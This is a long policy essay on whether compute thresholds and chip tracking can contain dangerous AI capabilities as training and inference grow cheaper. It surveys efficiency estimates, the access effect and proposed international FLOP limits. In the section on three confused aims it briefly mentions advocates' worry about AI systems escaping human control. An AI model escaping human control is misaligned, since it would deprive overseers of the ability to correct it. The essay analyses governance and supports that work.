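# Can limits on computing power keep dangerous AI from spreading as AI gets more efficient?

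## What a compute-based nonproliferation regime is

A compute-based nonproliferation regime is a set of laws and agreements meant to keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading by controlling the computer chips needed to build them. Parts of one already exist. In October 2022, the United States barred the sale of the most capable AI chips to Chinese organizations. Researchers have since proposed much broader schemes, in which inspectors would track every advanced chip from factory to data center.

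All these schemes get harder to enforce as the computers they must track become smaller and more numerous. Suppose that building an AI model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon takes a giant data center today, but in a few years, because chips and methods improve, takes only a single rack (one cabinet of stacked computers). Officials who want to contain that capability now have to watch a small number of very large buildings, but later they would have to know about every rack. Current methods can find a large data center, but Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, doubt that these methods can find a facility the size of a rack. Officials could inspect ever smaller machines, slow the improvement in chips and methods, or accept that the capability will eventually spread and prepare for it. Which of these makes sense depends on what the regime is for.

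### Compute, training and weights

"Compute" means computing work, and also the hardware that does it. The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Engineers measure a job in total FLOP and a machine in FLOP per second. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes an order, signed by President Biden in October 2023, that used both measures. Companies had to notify the government of any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster exactly at the reporting limit, running at full speed, would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. A compute threshold is a figure like either of these, above which a rule applies.

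Most AI work runs on GPUs, which are chips first developed for graphics. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, which costs about $40,000 according to the 2026 essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Analysts convert other hardware into "H100-equivalents" so they can add up different chips.

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, computers process enormous quantities of text, images or other data and gradually adjust the weights until the model performs well. During inference, a computer uses the finished weights to calculate an answer to a user's question. According to Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but can then run on a cluster of only a few. Most of the world's AI computing still goes to inference, because so many people use the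 models. The weights are stored in a file, which Barnett puts at around one terabyte for the top open-weight models, the ones anyone may download. A file that size fits on a portable drive.

### Why govern chips

Making an AI model takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern, and they give four reasons.

Compute is detectable, at least in large amounts. An Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, for example, would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, networking or storage. Clusters of that size fill buildings as large as several football fields, and their owners have to apply for permits and power. But an owner could hide chips underground or inside another industrial plant, and satellite images of a data center can't show whether its computers are training an AI model or processing payroll.

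Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can unplug it or cut its network connection. Two people cannot use the same computing power at once. By contrast, once data and algorithms are published, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and nobody can withdraw the copies.

Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips and measure their speed, memory and communication bandwidth. No comparable measure exists for the talent of a research team.

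The last reason is that very few companies control the supply chain. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data center GPUs. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced chips. To print the finest circuit patterns, it depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Koopmanschap and Barten add two more chokepoints. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory, and just three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips require. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental of computing power outside China. Governments that could inspect these few companies could register nearly every new AI chip before it reached a buyer.

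Some of these advantages weaken as dangerous models require less compute. Inspectors can still count chips, and the same factories still make them, but detection and exclusion work well because the quantities are large and expensive. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, acknowledge that as a given capability comes to need less power and money, it becomes harder to detect and harder to deny to anyone. Sastry and colleagues also advise governments to exempt small-scale computing from the controls, partly to protect privacy. That exemption is compatible with the regime while dangerous models require a data center, but once they require only a rack of servers, it would leave them outside the controls.

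Compute limits can already miss small, specialized models, because compute is a fair proxy for the power of a general-purpose system but a poor one for narrow tools. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A specialized model with dangerous uses could be just as small. The 2023 order tried to allow for this by setting a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But Heim and colleagues point out that a rule strict enough to catch such a model also catches harmless models of the same size.

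### The three pillars of nonproliferation

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published an influential version of the nonproliferation strategy in 2025. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, disagrees with it but calls it an unusually clear statement of the idea. It has three pillars:

- Compute security: tracking where advanced chips are, in order to restrict their spread.
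- Information security: locking down the weights of models that people could misuse.
- AI safeguards: technical measures that make a model less likely to help someone carry out an attack.

The pillars correspond to the ways an attacker might gain a dangerous capability: building a model, stealing one, or getting help from someone else's model.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other malicious actors. They do not offer it as a way to stay ahead of rival great powers, which they address separately with a scheme of mutual deterrence. They expect AI to become good enough at coding and science to make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen. They argue that some groups would certainly try, that present defenses would not reliably stop them, and that one success could kill thousands or millions of people.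 Toner accepts all of that but rejects the conclusion that strict and indefinite nonproliferation is the only way to manage the danger.

The pillars depend heavily on one another. *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap*, an essay on the falling cost of AI, observes that guarding weights against thieves is of little use if the thieves can afford to train an equivalent model themselves. A company can refuse requests and close accounts only while it controls the model, so it loses these safeguards when it releases the weights. Even a perfect registry of large clusters would not stop someone from running a stolen model on a few GPUs. Over a long period, though, compute security matters most because it is the only pillar that stops an outsider from training an equivalent model from scratch, but it is also the one that falling costs weaken.

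### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner's main argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns the most advanced systems at any given time, whatever they can do. For example, a government that wants to know how fast the leading companies are progressing has a frontier target. A fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability. Her examples are the ability to help a beginner break into the American power grid or make smallpox at home.

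The rules have to tighten year after year only if they target a fixed capability. A given capability gets cheaper as algorithms and chips improve, so more people can reach it (the access effect). *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap* gives a simple example in which training a model with some dangerous ability takes 1,000 high-end GPUs until somebody finds an algorithm that needs only 100. Before the discovery, a rule covering every cluster of 1,000 GPUs or more applies to everyone able to train the model. Afterwards, it misses anyone who owns between 100 and 999. To catch them, the authorities have to lower the threshold tenfold and inspect many more sites, most of them run by people doing nothing wrong.

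A frontier rule still works after the same discovery. A company that still owns 1,000 GPUs can use the saving to train a stronger model, so the most advanced models still come from the largest clusters. Those clusters have also been growing fast. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 onward, far faster than chips improved, because developers kept spending more. Regulators interested only in the leading developers could have raised their threshold every year and still covered them.

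The one way to avoid repeated tightening is to start strict. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors can keep detecting training to a given level only if the amount of compute they monitor either expands or starts large. Starting large means accepting the cost and intrusion of monitoring machines that are not yet dangerous, and even a generous margin eventually runs out if efficiency keeps rising.

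Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium, and Toner uses the same material to show where she thinks the nuclear comparison fails. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium and the degree of enrichment needed for a bomb kept falling. Tracking would be simple at first, but eventually anyone with a large enough plot of land would come under suspicion, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Bomb-making did not develop that way, but she says that in AI, something that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Her comparison of cluster and chip is a little loose, because running a model always takes far less compute than training one, and the gaming chip could not have trained the model. But an attacker who just wants to use the capability only needs to run the model.

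Heim and colleagues similarly argue that greater efficiency undermines compute governance to the extent that absolute capabilities matter, and does much less damage where relative capabilities matter. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) applies this idea to particular harms. Some harms may depend mostly on whether a model reaches a fixed level of capability, such as being able to reliably reproduce a software vulnerability or walk a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. In those cases, restricting compute delays an adversary but doesn't limit what the adversary can eventually do. Where further improvements in performance continue to bring an advantage, as they may in competition between states, restricting compute can preserve a lasting gap. The paper cautions that not every dangerous capability has a fixed threshold.

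One could object that the danger of misuse also depends on relative strength. If defenders always have better models than attackers, last year's hacking ability may stop being dangerous. Toner thinks this will work to some extent in some cases, and treats it as one part of preparing for a capability to spread. It seems more promising for software, where defenders can patch a flaw before an attack, than for an engineered virus, where defenders with better AI still have to produce vaccines and protective equipment. If a capability stays dangerous no matter what defenders have, the target is fixed, and the compute threshold has to keep falling as AI gets more efficient.

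### Three aims that people confuse

"Nonproliferation" can mean keeping a capability from terrorists and other non-state actors for good, delaying its spread, or halting dangerous AI development everywhere. Toner finds that advocates often conflate these goals. They cite the threat of terrorism to justify their proposals and imply that the controls must last indefinitely. When she presses them, many turn out to be at least as worried about AI systems escaping human control, and they expect progress so fast that the controls would matter only briefly. Their opponents argue against permanent surveillance, which some of these advocates never wanted.

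Permanent denial to non-state actors is the most demanding use of the three pillars. The capability being denied stays fixed and the denial never ends, so as AI gets more efficient, authorities must control smaller and smaller clusters in every country where someone could assemble one. Withholding technology is not enough. *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap* points out that a country cut off from foreign chips can develop its own supply, and that researchers elsewhere will arrive at the algorithms a company keeps secret. On this view, any lasting solution needs active enforcement against those who refuse to cooperate.

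Delaying the spread of a capability requires far less. Companies can hold back the weights of a new model for a year or two, protect them from theft and stop publishing their best methods, while governments restrict chip exports. None of this requires searching people's homes for GPUs. Toner favors limited measures of this kind because they lengthen what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time society has to prepare for a capability before it becomes widely available. The controls on any one capability are meant to lapse, so nobody has to keep enforcing them until it can run on a laptop.

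A worldwide halt to AI development would be aimed mainly at governments and large AI companies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would stop dangerous advances while leaving today's safe applications in use. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI. According to their colleague Barnett, states would need to ban training above a compute threshold, move all AI clusters above a certain size into monitored data centers, and track new chips to ensure they go only to these centers. States would also need to restrict research that could undermine the threshold and accept international verification.

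Barnett thinks slowing development takes largely the same machinery. Plan A, a proposal for a US-Chinese deal that would raise the permitted level of AI gradually, supports this view. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan would require chip factories, buyers and data centers to register and submit to inspection. Data centers that train AI would also have to publish the size of their training runs and prove what code they run, and the chips would eventually carry software that lets either government halt them remotely.

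A halt begins with the biggest clusters, at the frontier, but its target becomes a fixed capability once the parties agree on a level that nobody may exceed. Like any fixed capability, that level takes less compute to reach over time. Barnett accepts that the threshold must come down if better algorithms allow a catastrophically dangerous model to be trained below it. The halt therefore includes restrictions on research, which the three pillars do not, and which Barnett thinks are necessary for any restraint lasting more than a few months. These restrictions are meant to slow the fall in the threshold, so that inspectors have fewer small clusters to find.

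## Why a fixed AI capability gets cheaper every year

Training an AI model to a given level of performance gets cheaper because chips perform more operations per dollar each year and researchers find methods that need fewer operations. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard research collection, with 93 percent accuracy, and by 2021 it cost $5. Language models have also become cheaper to train. OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of rented computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

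In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) collect these examples and build a simple mathematical model of their consequences. In the model, the same progress that lets small developers reach an old capability also lets large developers reach a new one.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Let i be the money a developer spends on compute for training. Hardware price-performance, fₕ, converts that money into a budget of b operations, so b = fₕ(i). Algorithmic efficiency, fₐ, converts the operations into the performance p of the finished AI model, so p = fₐ(b). Putting the first equation into the second gives:

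p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Performance here means something researchers can measure directly, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do as a result, such as solve a coding problem. Performance rises continuously, but a capability may appear abruptly once performance passes a certain level.

Both functions improve over time, so the same investment i will buy higher performance p next year. This is the performance effect. The access effect is that the same p will require a smaller i. Suppose a developer had to spend $10 million last year to reach some level of performance. Spending $10 million today would exceed that level, and since performance rises with spending, a smaller sum would now reach it. On a graph of performance against spending, the rising curve has moved up and therefore also left, so every level of performance costs less.

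Pilz and colleagues then follow three actors with fixed budgets. A large investor spends heavily to build the most advanced models. A secondary actor, such as a company that adds AI features to its products, has a moderate budget, and an individual has very little money. An AI model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a fixed level.

At first, nobody can afford to train a model with Capability X. As chips and algorithms improve, the large investor becomes able to afford it, then the secondary actor, and eventually the individual, even though none of their budgets has grown. By the time the individual can train a model with Capability X, the large investor is training far more capable models.

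If Capability X is dangerous, society gets some warning when the large investor builds the first model that has it. Toner's adaptation buffer is the time from then until the capability becomes widely available. The useful part of that period may be shorter, though. Pilz and colleagues note that developers don't always discover what their models can do, and that some dangerous abilities may become known only after the public has access to the model.

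### What changes when the assumptions fail

The story of the three actors depends on three simplifications: budgets stay constant, everyone benefits equally from each improvement, and people can use only the models they train themselves.

The largest AI budgets have grown enormously. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, about 20 times as much as GPT-3. In *Our latest work*, a November 2026 listing from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Josh You estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent close to $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, for both training and running models, in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This growth widens the large investors' lead and means they reach Capability X sooner, while it is still very expensive. When an individual can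 afford it depends on efficiency and on the individual's own budget, so if neither changes, heavy spending by large investors lengthens the warning period. The effect is weaker if some of the extra money pays for research that makes training cheaper for everyone.

Improvements don't reach everyone equally either. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, which probably cost their internal teams less than they cost outside customers. An outsider therefore works with older versions of both fₐ and fₕ. Secrecy slows the access effect but doesn't stop it, because employees change companies and other researchers make the same discoveries independently.

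The third simplification fails whenever a developer sells access to a model, publishes its weights or has them stolen. Anyone who obtains the weights pays nothing for training, so the cost of training limits the spread only of capabilities that nobody has released or stolen.

When performance reaches a ceiling, large investors no longer benefit from the performance effect, but the access effect continues, so everyone else catches up. Programs for reading handwritten digits, for example, passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and a company that spent heavily on a better one today would gain almost nothing. The ceiling may be practical as well as technical. A voice-controlled device that only needs to recognize a fixed set of commands gets no more useful if its software learns rarer words.

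Some dangerous capabilities, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon, could have a practical ceiling too, which would make the leaders' advantage matter less. Pilz and colleagues point out that the leaders could still run far more copies of their models in defense, but doubt that this would be enough in fields that strongly favor the attacker. In other fields, a small lead can remain decisive. In algorithmic trading, for example, a firm profits from being slightly better than its rivals, however good they all become.

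Pilz and colleagues describe their curves as conceptual and make no claim about how steep they are. The time governments would have before a capability spreads depends on actual rates of improvement, and researchers disagree widely about these rates.

### How fast training becomes more efficient

Price-performance is the better understood of the two trends. According to Pilz and colleagues, the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or grew roughly 1.4 times a year. Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure because it doesn't appear on a specification sheet.

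The standard historical estimate is about three times a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues obtained it in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), starting from a known formula for a language model's error:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the error in predicting text, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the amount of text used in training. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues represented progress by multiplying N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year, as if a newer model had more weights and more text than it really did. They fitted the growth rates to data on language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months.

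Their estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Ho has since reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and acknowledges the weaknesses of the earlier work. The 95 percent confidence interval, recalculated with newer data, runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year. The method also assumes that all labs have equally good algorithms and data at any given time, which is plainly untrue. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

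Scher, a colleague of Barnett's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a more direct method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher scored models from 2023 to 2025 on an index that averages ten common benchmark tests. For each level of the index, Scher found the first model to reach it and each later model that did so with less training compute than any before, then fitted a line through these models to estimate how quickly the required compute fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold drop per year. A weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgment, was 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60.

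The individual results behind these figures range from about a twofold fall in required compute per year at one level to a nearly 30,000-fold fall at another. Each line connects between two and eight models. If the level with the 30,000-fold fall is left out and the other weights stay the same, the average drops from 57 to about 25.

In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic objected that Scher's trend lines start from models such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, which used so much compute for what they could do that almost any successor would look efficient beside them. When Scher reran the analysis without those two models, the average fell to 44× per year and the median stayed at 16×. The critic conceded that the two models were not driving the result, but still thought the median more trustworthy. The critic also forecast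 that the compute needed for one high score would fall about 13-fold over the following year, which Scher considered quite likely.

Barnett gives the range of published estimates as a factor of 3 to 60 per year, citing both Scher and Ho. The upper figure is Scher's weighted average, which is well above what either Scher or Ho expects. Scher expects a factor of about 20 per year overall, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is a factor of 10 per year, with a similar interval of 2 to 50. A factor of 10 to 20 therefore seems more reasonable for planning than either end of Barnett's range, although the evidence doesn't rule out the ends.

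### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Scher distinguishes catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls after someone first reaches it, from frontier progress, which is how much algorithmic advances improve the most advanced models for a given amount of compute. The frontier rate matters for whether AI could rapidly improve itself, while the catch-up rate matters for nonproliferation because it determines how soon others can copy what the leader has done.

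Catch-up may well be faster. Followers know that the capability is possible and often know roughly how the leader achieved it. They can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Analysts usually count only the compute for the small model, so the saving looks like a gain in efficiency even though the large model had to be trained first.

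An estimate for nonproliferation should include that saving only if outsiders have access to the teacher. Anyone can distill an open-weight model, and a customer may be able to distill a commercial one by collecting its answers. But if a company keeps a dangerous model entirely to itself, outsiders have no teacher. A second commenter on Scher's post argued that if distillation explains the fast rates, the implications for governance are less dire, because someone would still have to build the expensive original before anyone could make a cheap copy. This is reassuring only if companies withhold both the original and its outputs.

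Better data probably explains another large part of the progress. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If training became 10 times more efficient each year, it would have become about a million times more efficient between the two, but their designs don't differ enough to account for that. Over the same period, developers moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and synthetic text, which other AI models write for training. Ho thinks Beren Millidge makes the best case for this explanation but isn't convinced that the numbers support it, since some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

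Some gains also appear only at large scale. The 2024 estimate implies that pre-training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main inventions of that period on small models and could account for less than a factor of 10. They estimate that other inventions contributed less than another factor of 10, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

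They found much of the missing gain by comparing designs at increasing scale. The transformer, on which current language models are based, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³ operations, the total gain would exceed 20,000-fold, most of it from the transformer and from one later change in how developers balance a model's size against its training data. Ho points out that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so this estimate assumes the trend holds across a further factor of 100,000.

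If Gundlach and colleagues are right, developers got much of the measured improvement by using a few old inventions at ever larger scale. The gains could then slow if the largest training runs stopped growing, as they would under an international halt. The same inventions would also help less in training a small model. This problem affects Scher's method less, because it follows one level of capability at a time and measures the compute developers actually used. Ho also notes that models improved during the year before the review without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

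The estimates also depend on the choice of benchmark. Developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests, and the test questions may leak into its training data, so the compute needed for a given score can fall faster than the compute needed for the underlying ability. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more skeptical of the fast estimates, since the models also handle many tasks outside the tests. The compute needed to guide a novice through making a weapon could also fall at quite a different rate from the compute needed for the mathematics and science that most benchmarks cover.

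### The falling price of running a model

Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the inference cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and at each date looked for the cheapest model that could reach the score. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could answer 75 percent of the questions on a PhD-level science exam at an average cost of 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could do as well for four hundredths of a cent per question.

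How fast costs fall depends on the subject and on how long ago a model first reached the score. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics. They fell at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a score, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competitors bring the price down.

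Other studies of inference prices find slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year through a combination of cheaper chips, better algorithms and stronger competition between sellers. It then isolates the contribution of algorithms, about threefold a year, by looking only at open-weight models, which reduces the effect of competition, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this result with the eight-month halving time for training and a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The three figures are close, but this is weaker confirmation than it appears because the first concerns running models and the second concerns training them.

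*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows that estimates of how fast AI prices fall depend heavily on method, even with the same data. Zhu collected more than 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models. When Zhu followed the price of each individual model, as statistical agencies do for software, prices fell by about 10 percent a year. When Zhu compared models of equal quality, prices fell by about half each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer reasoning models produce much more text for each answer. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of the models, but it moved the estimated rate of decline by 0.49 log points a year, a large change compared with the main estimate of 0.73.

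Halving each year is far slower than a 13-fold fall. The estimates differ partly because Zhu measures prices across the whole market, while Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest model that can do the job. An attacker would presumably look for the cheapest too, so Roodman and Bye's method is more relevant to nonproliferation. But Nils Lehr, a reader of their article, objected that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so part of the fall comes from investors subsidizing prices. Someone running a stolen model on private hardware wouldn't receive that subsidy.

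Inference prices matter most once an attacker has the weights and only has to run them. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open-weight models that run on a consumer GPU trail the most advanced models by a year or less. If the weights remain secure, an outsider has to train a model, and the cost of doing so falls at the rate of catch-up progress in training multiplied by the improvement in chip price-performance. Only catch-up progress lowers the compute threshold, because the threshold is measured in operations rather than money.

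### From $100 million to $10,000

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability costs $100 million in compute today, about the reported cost of GPT-4. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of a each year and price-performance by a factor of h, then after t years the same capability costs:

$100 million / (a × h)ᵗ

If h is 1.37, price-performance doubles every 2.2 years, slightly slower than the historical rate. If a is 3, the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of 3 × 1.37 = 4.11 each year. A cost of $100 million would then take ln(10,000) / ln(4.11), or about 6.5 years, to fall by a factor of 10,000 to $10,000. If a is 60, it would take about 2.1 years.

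| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Years until the run costs $1 million | Years until it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 20 times | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 60 times | 1.0 | 2.1 |

A medium-sized company can afford $1 million, and many individuals could afford $10,000, a quarter of the price of a single H100. A government that planned on the threefold rate would expect more than six years to pass after the leader's first success before these individuals could repeat it. At Ho's best guess of 10 times a year, the gap would be three and a half years.

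The real interval would probably be longer than the one in the table. The calculation covers only the compute for one successful training run, not data, salaries or failed attempts. It assumes that an individual would have the leaders' latest methods and the engineering skill to use them. It also assumes that costs keep falling at a constant rate. If training costs fall more slowly as a capability ages, as inference prices do, the last steps toward $10,000 would take longer than the first.

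Most of the fall in cost in this calculation comes from better algorithms. At the threefold rate, they reduce the cost by a factor of about 1,300 over the six and a half years, while better chips reduce it by a factor of about 8. If algorithms stopped improving and chips continued at the same pace, the cost would take 29 years to fall to $10,000.

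## How far the compute threshold must fall, and where detection fails

According to Barnett, more efficient training creates two problems for a government that enforces a compute threshold. First, a company using a monitored data center may become able to train a catastrophically dangerous model without exceeding the threshold, so the government has to lower it. Second, the same model may come to need so little compute that it can be trained on a small cluster that nobody monitors. Lowering the threshold makes no difference there until somebody finds the cluster.

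Officials can fix the problem in monitored data centers by agreeing on a lower threshold, which may be politically hard but takes no new technology. To deal with small clusters, they first have to find them. Barnett expects compute-based governance to become infeasible if a single consumer GPU is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Current detection methods would probably fail much earlier, when training still needed thousands of AI chips.

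### Where four proposals set the limit

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for enforcing or verifying international agreements on AI, four of which name a limit on training compute. The strictest limit is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no approval.

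Existing models would have a separate limit of 10²³ operations of further training. Many of these models have public weights, so governments can't stop people from using them, but Scher and colleagues think governments could still prevent large changes to them.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10²⁵ operations as an example of an initial ceiling that would bring closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten list the same figure as the threshold for an outright ban. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would both ban training above 10²⁷ operations and begin licensing or reporting at 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path* would also cap computing speed at 10¹⁹ operations per second, and *Keep the Future Human* at 10²⁰.

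These figures don't all measure the same thing. *Keep the Future Human* counts every computation that contributed to a model's output, including data preparation, training, fine-tuning and running the model. If another AI model wrote some of the training data, that model's compute counts too. The total for a small model distilled from a large one would therefore include the large model's compute, whereas a rule that counted only the small model's own training would give a low total.

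The limits also differ greatly in how large a facility someone would need to break them. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations if they ran at half their theoretical speed in a low-precision number format. The table shows how many H100s could reach each limit in about four months under the same assumptions.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Oversight begins at | H100s that could reach the ban in four months |
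|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ operations | 10²² operations | 100 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ operations | No separate figure | 1,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 100,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 100,000 |

A ban at 10²⁷ is easier to enforce because only a very large data center could break it in that time. A ban at 10²⁴ applies to far more people. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that cloud companies often rent out hundreds or low thousands of GPUs for weeks to months, which is enough for a run of about that size. These renters use machines in known data centers, so a government could reach them through the cloud company, but it couldn't reach someone who owned 100 H100s that way.

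MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the team chose a limit as low as 10²⁴ operations. A training run of that size costs around a million dollars and is smaller than the runs behind some models that were near the frontier in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴. The team didn't consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense. But nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself, so the team chose a limit that was probably too low over one that might be too high.

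MIRI gives two reasons why scaling laws, such as the formula for a model's error in the previous section, can't determine where the limit should be. There is no known way to convert a model's error in predicting text into its ability to do something dangerous, and the formulas assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI accepts that its own limit is a gamble that 10²⁴ operations won't be enough to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins. It assumed that the agreement would begin in one or two years, and that the same compute would by then produce a more capable model.

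A lower limit also keeps dangerous training illegal for longer. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations to train today and efficiency improves tenfold a year. A ban on training runs above 10²⁷ operations would stop covering that model almost at once. A ban above 10²⁵ would cover it for two years, and a ban above 10²⁴ for three. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the two lower limits would cover it for 4.2 and 6.3 years.

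### How the limits would change

Scher and colleagues give the most detailed procedure for revising their limits. A technical body would propose changes, and any member of an executive council could veto them. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China. If waiting posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately change the compute limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of forbidden research. An emergency change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

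Thirty days is fast enough to keep up with gradual progress. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the compute needed for a given model falls by about 17 percent in 30 days. The emergency power would matter more after a sudden advance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for language models 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. After another advance of that size, a limit of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 1.4 × 10²³ to offer the same protection.

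But the council acts only by consensus, so either government could restore the looser limit by withholding its approval. A government might do that if the stricter limit would stop its own companies' training runs. It might also dispute whether the advance was real. The approval process for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would help with such disputes, because inspectors would see developers' models during training and could notice if the models were getting better for the same compute.

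Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts regularly revise the threshold. The panel would test models on a broad set of abilities and change the threshold when a model reached a given score with less compute than before. They would use the tests only to measure how fast efficiency is improving, not to replace the compute limit, because nobody can test for a danger that nobody has thought of. They don't specify which tests to use, and they recommend a substantial safety margin until testing becomes more reliable. Estimates of efficiency growth depend heavily on the choice of tests and models, so the panel could easily disagree about how far to lower the limit.

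They offer the European Union's AI Act as a precedent for quick revision. The Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can change that threshold without a full vote of parliament. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the Act contains no formula for adjusting it. The paper also cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ because so many developers now train larger models. Raising it would keep the rules aimed at frontier models, but covering all models above a fixed level of capability requires lowering it as training gets more efficient.

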